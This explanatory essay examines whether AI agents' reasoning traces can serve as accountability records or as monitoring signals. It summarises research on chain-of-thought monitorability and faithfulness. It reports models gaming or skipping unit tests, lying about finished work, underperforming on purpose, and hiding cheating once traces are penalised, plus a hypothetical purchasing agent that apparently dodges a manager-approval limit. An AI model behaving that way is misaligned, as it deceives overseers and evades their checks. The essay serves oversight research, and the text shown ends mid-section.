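# Agent reasoning traces as records for accountability or aids for oversight

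## What a reasoning trace is and the two uses made of it

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as searching a database, sending an email, editing a file or placing an order. Many of the models that run agents write working notes before they answer or act. These notes are called the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A company can keep the trace with a log of what the agent did, and the trace has two distinct uses. Auditors, lawyers and regulators may want to use it to establish what happened and who is accountable for it. Safety researchers want to use it to notice misbehaviour, preferably while somebody can still stop it.

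### How a model comes to write its reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just written. Developers of reasoning models use this by training them to write at length before answering, and this writing is the reasoning trace. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The reward normally depends on the final answer and not on the trace, so the trace can contain things that training has discouraged in answers, such as an intention to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, bases its case for reading traces on this fact.

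They also argue from the design of the models. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading systems, the calculation for each token runs through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it as text and reads it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which works as a kind of scratch memory. On easier tasks the model could manage without writing, though it often writes out its reasoning anyway.

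In an agent, this happens in a loop. The model reasons, then writes a tool call, which is an instruction that the surrounding software carries out. The software returns the output as text, and the model may reason again before its next call.

Suppose a manufacturer leaves an AI purchasing agent running overnight. The manufacturer gives it the latest steel index and instructs it to adjust the price in a contract for brackets, then reorder stock. Company rules require a manager's approval for any order above $50,000.

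| Time | Part of the transcript | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | Reasoning | Steel index down 6% since last review, so the price should go from $50 to $47 a unit. |
| 02:14:08 | Reasoning | 1,060 units at $47 is $49,820. Under the approval limit. |
| 02:14:10 | Tool call | Set contract price to $47. Output: price updated. |
| 02:14:13 | Reasoning | No manager online before 08:00. No approval needed, so order now. |
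| 02:14:15 | Tool call | Order 1,060 units. Output: order accepted. |

The three lines of reasoning are the reasoning trace. The two tool calls and their outputs are the action log, which in other runs would also include messages and approvals. Together, the trace and the log make up the transcript. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent audit trails, attributes harm to sequences of actions rather than single ones, and the bracket order is an example. Neither call looks wrong alone, but at the old price the order would have come to $53,000 and needed a signature. An investigator would want to know whether the agent repriced the contract because the index had fallen or to get under the approval limit.

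### Which version of the reasoning a reader gets

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates four layers of access, from closest to the model to farthest from it. The first is the model's internal computation, the numerical activity inside the network, which specialists can probe but nobody can read as prose. The second is the raw trace, the reasoning as the model wrote it. The third is the summarised trace, a shortened or filtered version that the provider shows instead. The fourth is the user-facing explanation, which appears in an interface or a report.

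Information can be lost at each step from the model's computation to what a reader sees. The three raw lines may already omit part of the computation. For example, the approval limit may have influenced the new price, but no line records that influence. A summary might read "Checked the index, updated the price and confirmed the order was within limits." That is accurate but omits the $180 margin and the manager's absence. By morning the purchasing department might see only "Brackets restocked at a 6% saving." Li and colleagues warn that a summary can also remove hesitation and self-correction, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not measure these losses, since their experiments covered only internal computation and raw traces.

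Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers customers no setting that returns the raw trace, according to its documentation page *Thinking*. The most they can read is a summary written by a different model, and the newest models return no readable reasoning by default. Customers do receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which their software sends back so that the model can continue from it. Some passages are redacted for safety reasons. Several recent Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. These updates are not reasoning, but in the summarised setting they look identical to it, so an auditor could easily mistake a status note for deliberation.

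OpenAI's developer documentation describes a similar arrangement, in which raw reasoning stays hidden and customers have to ask for a summary. Some customers have zero data retention, which means that, with some exceptions, the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after processing. These customers get the reasoning back in encrypted form. The manufacturer in the example could therefore have what looks like a complete record of the night's run but be unable to read the reasoning that explains it.

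OpenAI hid the reasoning traces of o1, its first reasoning model, from users. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model, gave reasons that included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. According to the announcement, a trace is useful for monitoring only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI could not train the trace to comply with its policies. It also did not want to show users traces without that training.

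Copying has since become a prominent concern. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another, and reasoning is especially valuable for this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes industrial-scale campaigns with thousands of fake accounts, some of which edited earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. The company is also concerned about privacy, because a trace can contain private information that isn't visible in the encrypted transcript, and someone who inspects the file might then share it without knowing the information is there.

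### Faithfulness and monitorability

An investigator who obtains the raw trace still needs to know how far it reflects the computation that produced the answer, a property called faithfulness. Monitorability is a separate property, defined as how well a given monitor can detect a given behaviour from the trace and the actions, so it depends on the monitor as well as the trace.

A monitor can miss an error even when the trace is faithful. If the model arrived at $47 exactly as the index calculation shows, but the contract refers to a different steel index, which had not moved, then the trace contains an accurate record of the mistake. A monitor that lacks the contract, or cannot interpret it, would still find the calculation sensible and let the order through.

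Li and colleagues encountered a similar problem with security analyses of computer code. DeepSeek-14B, a model whose weights are public, wrote the analyses, and a jury of three OpenAI models graded them. The jury saw the code, DeepSeek's trace and answer, and the correct answer. Its grade matched the human grade in 42% of cases, while calling every analysis correct would have matched in 53%. In one case all three jurors accepted an account of a memory flaw that could not occur. The evidence that the traces were faithful is weaker. Suppressing a pattern of internal activity associated with spotting a vulnerability changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while suppressing random patterns changed 5 to 11. That suggests a causal link between the stated reasoning and the answer, but it doesn't prove that the trace includes everything that influenced the answer.

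Suppose instead that the approval limit did drive the new price and that the remark about the index is a rationalisation. The trace is then unfaithful, but a monitor told to look for orders just below the limit will still flag the run, because the figures show that the order is just below it. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added false expert endorsements to exam questions and asked a monitor which answers had changed as a result. It classified all 22 test cases correctly. But a rule that used only the final answers did equally well, and seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model failed. The monitor's success therefore did not establish whether the traces were faithful.

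Finding out why the agent repriced the contract requires a faithful trace, but stopping the order before the supplier ships often doesn't.

### The trace as a record

Using a trace as a record means relying on it afterwards to establish what happened and who is accountable. The trace must be complete, because omitting the remark about the absent manager would change the account of what happened. It must also be secure, so that nobody can rewrite that remark undetected once a dispute begins. It must link each step to a particular agent and to the people who instructed that agent. It needs timestamps to show that the repricing came before the order. Somebody must also keep the file, perhaps for years, because the dispute may start long after the brackets arrive.

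*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues for records of this quality. It claims that an agent system can be accountable only if an auditor can reconstruct its behaviour from trustworthy evidence, and it sets five conditions for the record. The record must make the relevant actions recoverable and cover their context, including retries and approvals. It must contain enough to decide whether the agent complied with policy, and it must let the auditor trace responsibility back through whoever delegated the task. It must also be protected against silent changes, which the paper reports software can do with little delay.

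Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For the compliance condition, Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never captured, no number of other entries can establish whether the agent obeyed it. If the bracket order had needed a signature, a log with no field for approvals could not show whether the agent had obtained one.

Completeness is the hardest of these demands to define. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that logs built for debugging may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient. Logging everything is a poor remedy, because detailed logs expose credentials, private records and employees' conduct to people who don't need to see them. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) concedes that the parties to a dispute may not even agree on what is relevant. A log can therefore be complete only for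 a particular purpose, and a company must often choose what to log before it knows that purpose.

### The trace as a signal

Monitoring means reading traces to detect misbehaviour, usually with another model and often while the agent is running. In the scheme Korbak and colleagues describe, the monitor flags anything suspicious in the trace. The surrounding system can then block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case for closer review.

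Those who use traces for oversight accept that they are incomplete, but argue that an incomplete trace can still reveal a great deal. For example, models that exploited flaws in their tests have first written things like "Let's hack". Even a monitor that raises many false alarms can be useful where it is easy to have the model try again. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Nobody in this group proposes relying on it exclusively. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists it as one layer of defence alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review.

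A monitor needs only some of a trace's informative content. To prevent harm, it must also work quickly. In the purchasing run, the order comes two seconds after the remark about the manager. The most troublesome requirement is freedom from training pressure, which is any reward or selection in training that depends, directly or indirectly, on the trace's content. If a developer penalised the purchasing model for writing that no manager was online, the model might learn to stop dodging approvals, or it might equally learn to keep dodging them and leave out the remark. Obfuscation is misbehaviour that continues when the trace no longer mentions it.

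The pressure can also be indirect. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so rewarding answers that look good may change the trace as well. If human raters see the trace, their reactions to it can affect later rewards. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix faults in training may, over several rounds, favour models whose traces the monitor fails to flag. Korbak and colleagues do not know how much of this pressure a model can undergo before its traces become harder to monitor. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when making decisions about training and release. They also accept that developers might supervise the reasoning directly where the improvement in behaviour would justify some loss of monitorability.

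Their case is strongest for long, difficult schemes, which a model cannot carry out without written working. The bracket order, by contrast, needs only arithmetic that a capable model could do without writing anything, so the three lines in its trace are there out of habit. A clean trace from such a task is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, and many commercial disputes will concern acts this simple.

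The two uses can also conflict. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers show traces to users, who could then report problems, but made no recommendation because visible traces might push developers to train them to look safe, partly to avoid legal and reputational risk. Using traces as records exposes them to the people who create that risk. For example, if a customer loses a lawsuit over the remark about the manager, the provider has a motive to sell a model that would not write it.

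### Leaving the reasoning out of the record

One response is to use the action log as the record and leave the reasoning out of it. The engineer Tian Pan (2026), in *Your Chain-of-Thought Is a Story, Not an Audit Log*, calls a trace "evidence of narration, not evidence of execution". An agent may write that it checked a permission when it did not. In the purchasing run, the agent wrote in its trace that no manager was online, but the log contains no call to check. *Right to History* (2026) therefore asks for a lasting action record that outsiders can verify and that is tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. Nian and colleagues are closer to this position than their broad language suggests, since their unit of audit is the action that bears on policy, such as a tool call or an approval, and they expressly do not ask for every internal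 state of the model.

Others want logs to include the agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log reasoning traces along with tool calls, including plans the agent rejected and the influence of information it retrieved. *Designing for Accountable Agents* similarly asks for the options an agent considered and its justifications. An action log doesn't record rejected plans. In the bracket case, it would show a price of $47 and an order for 1,060 units. If liability depended on why the agent chose that price, the trace would be the only direct evidence, whether or not it was faithful.

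Monitoring does not require anyone to keep the trace, since the provider could delete it after a monitor has read it. Deletion would spare developers some of the legal pressure, but investigators would lose whatever they might have learned from the trace. It is unclear whether companies can preserve reasoning for courts and regulators without giving developers a reason to train models to produce less candid traces. If they cannot, it is also unclear whether investigators could learn enough from the action log alone.

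## How much an incomplete trace reveals in OpenAI's monitorability tests

In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tests how much a monitor can learn from a trace that may be incomplete. They built 13 evaluations, which OpenAI divides into 24 environments, and ran them on OpenAI's reasoning models and, for tasks that require no tools, on models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, read what the tested model had written or done and had to predict one specific thing about that model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated.

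To score such a prediction, the researchers must already know the right answer. That is difficult when the prediction is about why a model did something, because nobody can observe the reason directly. Guan and colleagues designed three kinds of test to get around this problem.

### Three kinds of test

Intervention tests change one thing in the prompt and compare the model's behaviour over many runs with and without the change. If the behaviour differs, the change caused the difference, and the monitor should find signs of its influence in the trace. In one test, the model diagnoses patients, and the change is to add the patient's own guess. Another adds an attribute such as gender to an assistant's stored memories of a user, then checks whether its recommendations on money or parenting shift. Some tests give the model a reason to underperform by telling it that it will not be deployed if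 it shows dangerous expertise. One trace from such a test included the words "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."

Process tests use mathematics and physics problems that can be solved in only a few ways. Human experts list these routes, each of which relies on at least one known theorem. When the model answers correctly, the monitor has to find one of the listed routes in the trace. For a question about the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, the experts accepted three routes.

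Outcome-property tests use tasks in which the result reveals what the model did. Some of the coding tasks are impossible, so a model whose code passes every check must have gamed the checks. In others, all the tools fail, and the monitor has to notice whether the model pretends to have finished the work. In a third group, the model is told to sabotage a codebase while doing a genuine task, and the monitor does not see that instruction.

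The dispute over the bracket order is an intervention question: did the approval limit make a difference to the price?

### The score and its arithmetic

Guan and colleagues score monitors with g-mean², the product of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor's score is its true positive rate (the share of bad runs it flags) multiplied by its true negative rate (the share of acceptable runs it leaves alone). A monitor with 99% on each rate scores 0.9801. Flagging runs by coin toss scores 0.25, and flagging every run scores zero. The researchers avoided more familiar measures such as accuracy because those depend on how often a model misbehaves, so a difference between two models might only mean that one misbehaves more often.

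The process tests have no reliable negatives, since a model can follow a valid route and then get the multiplication wrong. The researchers therefore set the true negative rate to 1 and score the monitor only on what it finds.

Intervention tests need a larger adjustment. Guan and colleagues give the example of a four-option question with a hint. The model picks the hinted option 25% of the time by chance without the hint, and 85% of the time with it. The hint therefore accounts for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the hinted answers. The true share could be as high as 94% if the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, so a monitor receives the maximum sensitivity score once it flags 71% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 60% of them scores 0.60 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.85. The researchers then multiply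 this score by the geometric mean of the true negative rates with and without the hint. If both rates were 98%, the final score would be 0.83.

This calculation gives a rate over many runs, which is enough to compare monitors, but it does not identify which of the hinted answers the hint caused. An investigator usually has one run on file and wants to know what caused the answer in that run.

### Reading traces and reading actions

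Guan and colleagues gave some monitors only the trace, some only the actions (tool calls, their outputs and the final answer) and some everything. Monitors with everything generally did best, but those with only the trace did far better than those with only the actions. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) puts the overall g-mean² at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. A company that keeps the action log but discards the reasoning, as some designs for accountable agents would allow, therefore loses much of what a later reader could use to spot misconduct.

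Scores varied widely around the average. In most of the outcome-property tests, the monitors caught nearly all the misbehaviour. Where they scored lower, the cause was false alarms, often because a model had attempted sabotage and failed. The monitors did badly when the tools failed and the model lied about having done the work. Such a lie takes no planning, so the model had little need to write anything down. OpenAI also reports very low monitorability on a test of sycophancy, in which the model judges who was at fault in a personal anecdote and tends to side with the user.

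All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have inflated the results for OpenAI's models if the monitor and the monitored model write in similar ways. Among the models tested without tools, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable traces, although its actions alone were relatively informative.

Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Many models have a setting for how much they reason, so whoever deploys one has some control over how easy it is to monitor. To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pre-training compute (pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text). A smaller model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it cost more to run and gave up a little capability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability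 tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

Reinforcement learning did less damage to monitorability than many researchers had feared. Over two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, with a noticeable dip midway through the Codex run. Two runs are limited evidence, and neither included the more dangerous kind of training, which deliberately rewards or penalises the content of the trace.

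The researchers also tried asking the model afterwards, with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Reading the reasoning that the model wrote before replying helped monitors more than reading the reply alone. An investigator could use the same method months later if somebody had kept the original prompt, trace and answer for the model to reread. But the model would be writing the new reasoning later, from the old text, so the new reasoning would need its own evidence of faithfulness.

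### Correcting for noise

In April 2026 the same team released most of its datasets and its scoring code. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also corrected a fault in the intervention scores. The team had sampled each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and kept every question on which the intervention seemed to have an effect. But if an intervention does nothing, chance alone will produce an apparent effect on about half the questions, and the monitor then loses marks for failing to detect an influence that never existed.

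The team's remedy is to keep only questions with an effect of more than 1.96 standard errors. Some questions pass partly because luck exaggerated their effect, so selecting and scoring questions on the same samples would bias the score. Luck in one set of samples doesn't carry over to another, so the team splits the samples at random, using 60% to select questions and the other 40% to calculate the score.

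The correction changed one of the original findings. On the test that gives models a reason to underperform, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a reinforcement learning run, which could have meant the model was learning to hide its reasons. After the correction, fewer than 10% of questions qualified from about training step 600, so the team no longer reports a score there. The model had largely stopped deliberately underperforming, and it is unknown whether a monitor would have caught it if it had continued.

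OpenAI has promised to include these tests in the system cards, or safety reports, of future reasoning models as long as it relies on monitoring traces. Others can now run them too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the public tests and the two-stage filter to another developer's model and compares it with an open-weight model of similar size.

### A good alarm and poor proof

Even a high score can mean little for a single run. In a hypothetical example, a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. Its monitor catches 80% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

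| | Bad runs | Acceptable runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | about 5,000 | about 5,080 |
| Not flagged | 20 | about 994,900 | about 994,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor's g-mean² is 0.80 × 0.995 = 0.796, near the top of the range that Duzan and Cooper Stickland give for OpenAI's suite. The monitor is very useful as an alarm because reviewers can read about 5,080 runs instead of a million and still find 80 of the 100 bad ones. At five minutes per review, that takes about 420 hours, compared with more than 83,000 hours to read every run.

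A flag is very weak proof that a particular run is bad. Only 80 of the 5,080 flagged runs (1.6%) are bad, so treating a flag as a finding of misconduct would be wrong about 98 times in 100. The absence of a flag is better evidence of innocence, but mainly because bad runs were rare to begin with. Without a flag, the chance that a run is bad falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50,000, which still leaves 20 bad runs undetected.

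A flag is stronger evidence of misconduct when misconduct is more common. According to a summary by AEI, a US think tank, OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in about 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses, and 81% of the responses its monitor flagged were deceptive. The invented monitor would do nearly as well at that rate. If 21,000 of a million runs were bad, it would correctly flag 16,800 and wrongly flag about 4,900 others, so 77% of its flags would be right. A provider that advertises its monitor's precision should therefore also disclose how common misbehaviour was in the test.

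A second check can help if it is independent. Suppose another monitor with the same error rates examined the 5,080 flagged runs. It would flag 64 of the bad runs and about 25 of the acceptable ones, so 72% of the runs flagged twice would be bad. But two monitors that read the same trace are unlikely to be independent, because one misleading sentence could cause both to make the same mistake. Approval records or a supplier's own emails would be a better second check.

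### Influences that traces leave out

OpenAI measures monitorability because it considers full faithfulness too strict a requirement for a safety tool, and perhaps impossible to measure. But someone who uses a trace to establish why an agent acted can't ignore faithfulness as easily, and there is considerable evidence that traces omit things that affected the answer.

The best-known experiments are Anthropic's from 2025, which Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to one of the options. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, a leaked answer key and a visual pattern. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left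 the hint out tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

Those rates are now mainly of historical interest. Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged its hints 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the earlier figure, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The grading method also affected the results, with two methods giving overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% on the same 10,276 cases. No single percentage can therefore describe how faithful a model's traces are.

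Young's results also give a reason to keep traces even though they are unreliable, because they often mention hints that the final answers omit. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the traces and none of the final answers did.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they sampled more traces for the same question, the chance that at least one mentioned a hint from a professor rose sharply, which suggests that the hint shaped the reasoning even when the model didn't write it down. The chance barely rose for hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares. Their automated judge was also poor at recognising mentions, with a precision of 36%. If they are right,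 a monitor can recover omissions by sampling repeatedly. Repeated sampling is less help with a record, because there is only one trace from the night of the bracket order.

Hints in exam questions are artificial, but two studies from the second half of 2026 used tasks closer to ordinary work. Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested seven models on tasks such as choosing a flight or rating a job applicant, and added an irrelevant detail that swayed the result. In one version the user mentioned the detail in passing, and in the other the prompt included an instruction to act on it and conceal having done so. They told the monitor which detail to look for.

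| Task | Detected when told to conceal | Detected when mentioned in passing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 62% | 16% |
| Rating essays, applicants, patients or poems | 68% | 57% |
| Hard exam questions with a pattern in the sample answers | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% |

Models ordered to hide something often wrote the orders into their traces. Casual influences were harder to catch, except in the coding task, and well-meant instructions made them harder still to detect. When the researchers told models to focus on practical factors such as price and timing, detection in the first task fell from 16% to 5%, yet the detail swayed the choices almost as often as before. When models rated job applicants, an instruction to judge substance cut detection from 46% to 9%. An employer that gives such an instruction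 in good faith could end up with ratings that are still biased, even though the traces look fairer. The monitor saw only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, so some of the influences it missed may have appeared in the raw traces.

The other study concerns the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out what matters. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to diagnose thyroid disease. They used only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without a trace. They deleted one fact about the patient and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry marked "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either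 fact as a reason, though models often restated all the patient's details at the start.

The model may have reasoned in the trace about other things and added the patient's sex at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues introduced the fact only after the model had settled on its answer. This reproduced about 7% of the effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had therefore come through the written reasoning, even though it did not appear there. Bürger and colleagues suspect that a factor becomes visible once the model needs many consecutive steps to work out its implications.

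Duzan and Cooper Stickland found some evidence for that. When they broke the irrelevant detail into a chain of facts that the model had to connect, detection in the first task rose from 12% to 51%. Most models had to reason in writing once the chain reached six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until it reached 15. Both studies used harmless tasks, and Bürger and colleagues tested no model above 31 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to a large model planning sabotage. The two studies are closer to the bracket order, in which the suspected influence is a single number that the model could account for in one step.

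### What someone citing a trace should have to show

Readers can also misjudge what a trace does contain. The jury in Li and colleagues' November 2026 security study did so despite having the correct answers. In the case that fooled all three jurors, DeepSeek-14B wrote that a stray end-of-text marker would make a program underestimate the length of some text and then copy too much of it into memory. This plausible-sounding claim is wrong because the functions that measure the text and the functions that copy it stop at the same marker.

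The jury failed on traces from two other models as well. Across all three models, human reviewers had judged 34 analyses incorrect. The jury agreed on only four and rated most of the rest "partially correct". When the researchers required jurors to quote evidence from the code, the jury accepted almost nothing as correct. A second human expert with the same materials agreed moderately with the first (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury's agreement with either expert was only about 0.15. The test set was built to include a high share of cases that monitors get wrong, and a jury of models from three companies did better on a simpler right-or-wrong question. But the study still gives good reason to doubt an automated reading of a technical trace, even when the reader has the answer key.

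In their other study, on false expert endorsements, the monitor succeeded but didn't need the traces. Across a wider group of cases, 73% of the traces mentioned the supposed expert, but a mention doesn't establish that the endorsement affected the answer in the way the trace describes.

Li and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a trace to make a claim about oversight should attach a "licensing statement" showing how far the evidence justifies the claim. The claimant must name the property claimed, such as faithfulness or monitorability, and identify the version of the reasoning examined. For each link in the argument (from the model's computation to the trace, from the trace to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict), the claimant must also state whether tests support it, tests have failed to support it, or it is an assumption. A conclusion is licensed if tests support every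 link it needs, conditionally licensed if some links are assumed, and not licensed if any link was tested and not supported.

One example is a university that audits an AI tutor for deference to authority. The test evidence justifies using the monitor to flag answers swayed by authority in cases like those tested. The university can treat the answers as based on the stated reasoning only if someone tests whether they are. The evidence does not justify showing students the trace as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

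The same approach would separate several claims that people could make about the bracket order:

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| The trace contains the remark about the absent manager. | The raw trace |
| The order deserved a review. | A monitor tested on similar orders, which does better than a simple rule about order values |
| The price depended on the stated fall in the steel index. | Reruns in which someone edits the 6% in the trace and the price changes accordingly |
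| The approval limit did not influence the price. | Tests showing that this model's traces reveal such influences when they exist |

Liability might depend on the last claim, which is the hardest to support. The manufacturer could rerun the agent many times without the approval limit and see how often it still chose $47. That would require the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same steel index, so somebody would have to keep much more than the trace. The result would again be a rate. If the agent chose $47 much less often without the limit, the manufacturer would know that the limit often mattered, but not whether it mattered that night.

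Some critics object that partial monitoring is useful without all this evidence, or that better monitors will soon close the gap. Li and colleagues accept that monitors will improve and that imperfect traces have value. But they reply that a better monitor doesn't make the trace faithful, and that once monitors surpass human experts, agreeing with those experts won't be enough to validate them. To check a claim that code is exploitable, for instance, someone would need to run the exploit. Their template also has no entry for whether anyone altered the trace after the model wrote it, which a court would probably ask about first.

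## Grading visible reasoning, by experiment and by accident

A check for tampering would show whether anyone had edited the purchasing agent's trace after the night of the order, but not whether the developer had trained the model, months earlier, to leave out certain remarks. OpenAI demonstrated in 2025 that training can have this effect. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had accidentally let graders see traces.

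### How reward reaches a trace

In a typical round of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at one task, each with its own trace, actions and answer. A grader, which may be a program that runs tests or another language model that reads the work, scores every attempt. The training software then adjusts the model to make the text of higher-scoring attempts more likely and that of lower-scoring attempts less likely. The adjustment covers the trace as well as the answer, even when the grader saw only the answer.

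A grader that also sees the trace can reward its wording. Suppose the purchasing model attempts the bracket order three times in training, and the grader is instructed to penalise attempts to evade approval rules.

| Attempt | What the agent did | What its trace mentioned | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cut the price and ordered at 02:14 | No manager online | 2 |
| B | Cut the price and ordered at 02:14 | Nothing about a manager | 9 |
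| C | Waited for a manager to review the price | A manager should see this | 9 |

Training rewards the model for waiting for a manager, as in C, but also for placing the same order as in A and leaving out the remark, as in B. The grader cannot distinguish B from an innocent order, so it gives B and C the same score, and the model may learn whichever behavior is easier.

Training on answers can also change a trace that no grader reads, because the same network writes both. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe several other causes in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, the March 2025 OpenAI paper behind much of the present concern. A penalty on long traces, meant to save money, can push reasoning out of the text and into the model's internal computation. If users see summaries of the reasoning when they choose between two answers, their choices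 can reward reasoning that summarises well. Developers also train models on worked examples before reinforcement learning, which can then reinforce whatever habits those examples contain.

Such habits can pass from one model to the next. According to *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model learned early in training from transcripts of earlier Claude models. Those had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer that has stopped grading traces could therefore still train a model on the results of earlier grading.

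Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. One run included a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting point. The model trained with the penalty cheated while its reasoning did not match its output, and the one trained without it cheated openly. A single pair of runs proves little, but it suggests that a penalty can make reasoning misleading even when nobody aimed it at the content of the trace.

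### OpenAI's experiment of March 2025

Baker and colleagues began with a live training run of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. The model had to write code that passed unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works. It learned two shortcuts that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped the tests. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it.

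GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, read the attempts and looked for signs of cheating. Both shortcuts leave distinctive text in the code, so the researchers could find them afterwards with a text search and count how many GPT-4o had caught.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
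| Actions, outputs and the trace | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The precision figures are rough because the monitor was looking for any kind of cheating, and when it correctly flagged a third kind, the text search counted that as a false alarm. The monitor flagged the skipped tests before OpenAI's staff noticed them, and it also found rarer tricks that worked only on particular problems. In one trace, the model's reasoning covered how to "fudge" a function so that a check always passed.

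Baker and colleagues tested whether a developer with a monitor this good could simply penalise the model whenever the monitor objects. They trained a less advanced model on similar tasks, where it could edit the test files although the instructions forbade it. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed every test at first but failed at least one after they restored the original tests. This measure did not depend on the trace, so they could detect cheating whether or not the model wrote about it.

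With no penalty, the model learned to cheat and wrote openly about doing so. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the trace caught almost all of the cheating. In the other run, an attempt earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag it. That model cheated less and solved more problems honestly, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. Its traces read like ordinary planning and did not mention the cheating that followed.

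Baker and colleagues compared the penalised and unpenalised models when each had up to 32 tries at producing a solution the monitor would accept. Early in training, the penalised model produced more honest solutions and cheated no more than the unpenalised one. About a quarter of the way through, the penalised model's cheating rose quickly, while the unpenalised model's accepted solutions stayed mostly honest. The drawback of filtering was that by the middle of training the unpenalised model often failed to produce anything acceptable in 32 tries, though its traces remained useful.

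The researchers could see the turning point only because they had a separate measure of cheating. A developer without one would see more passing tests and fewer alarms, and might reasonably conclude that the training had worked. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend leaving traces unrestricted and keeping them for monitoring, even if this makes the model somewhat less capable or more expensive.

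The monitor in the penalty experiment read only the trace. A monitor that could also see the edited tests would have caught these simple cheats, and a more elaborate scheme may be difficult to carry out without writing it down. The experiment shows that direct pressure on the trace can teach a model to misbehave without mentioning it, but not how much pressure that takes in a large commercial model.

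### Later evidence, and attempts at repair

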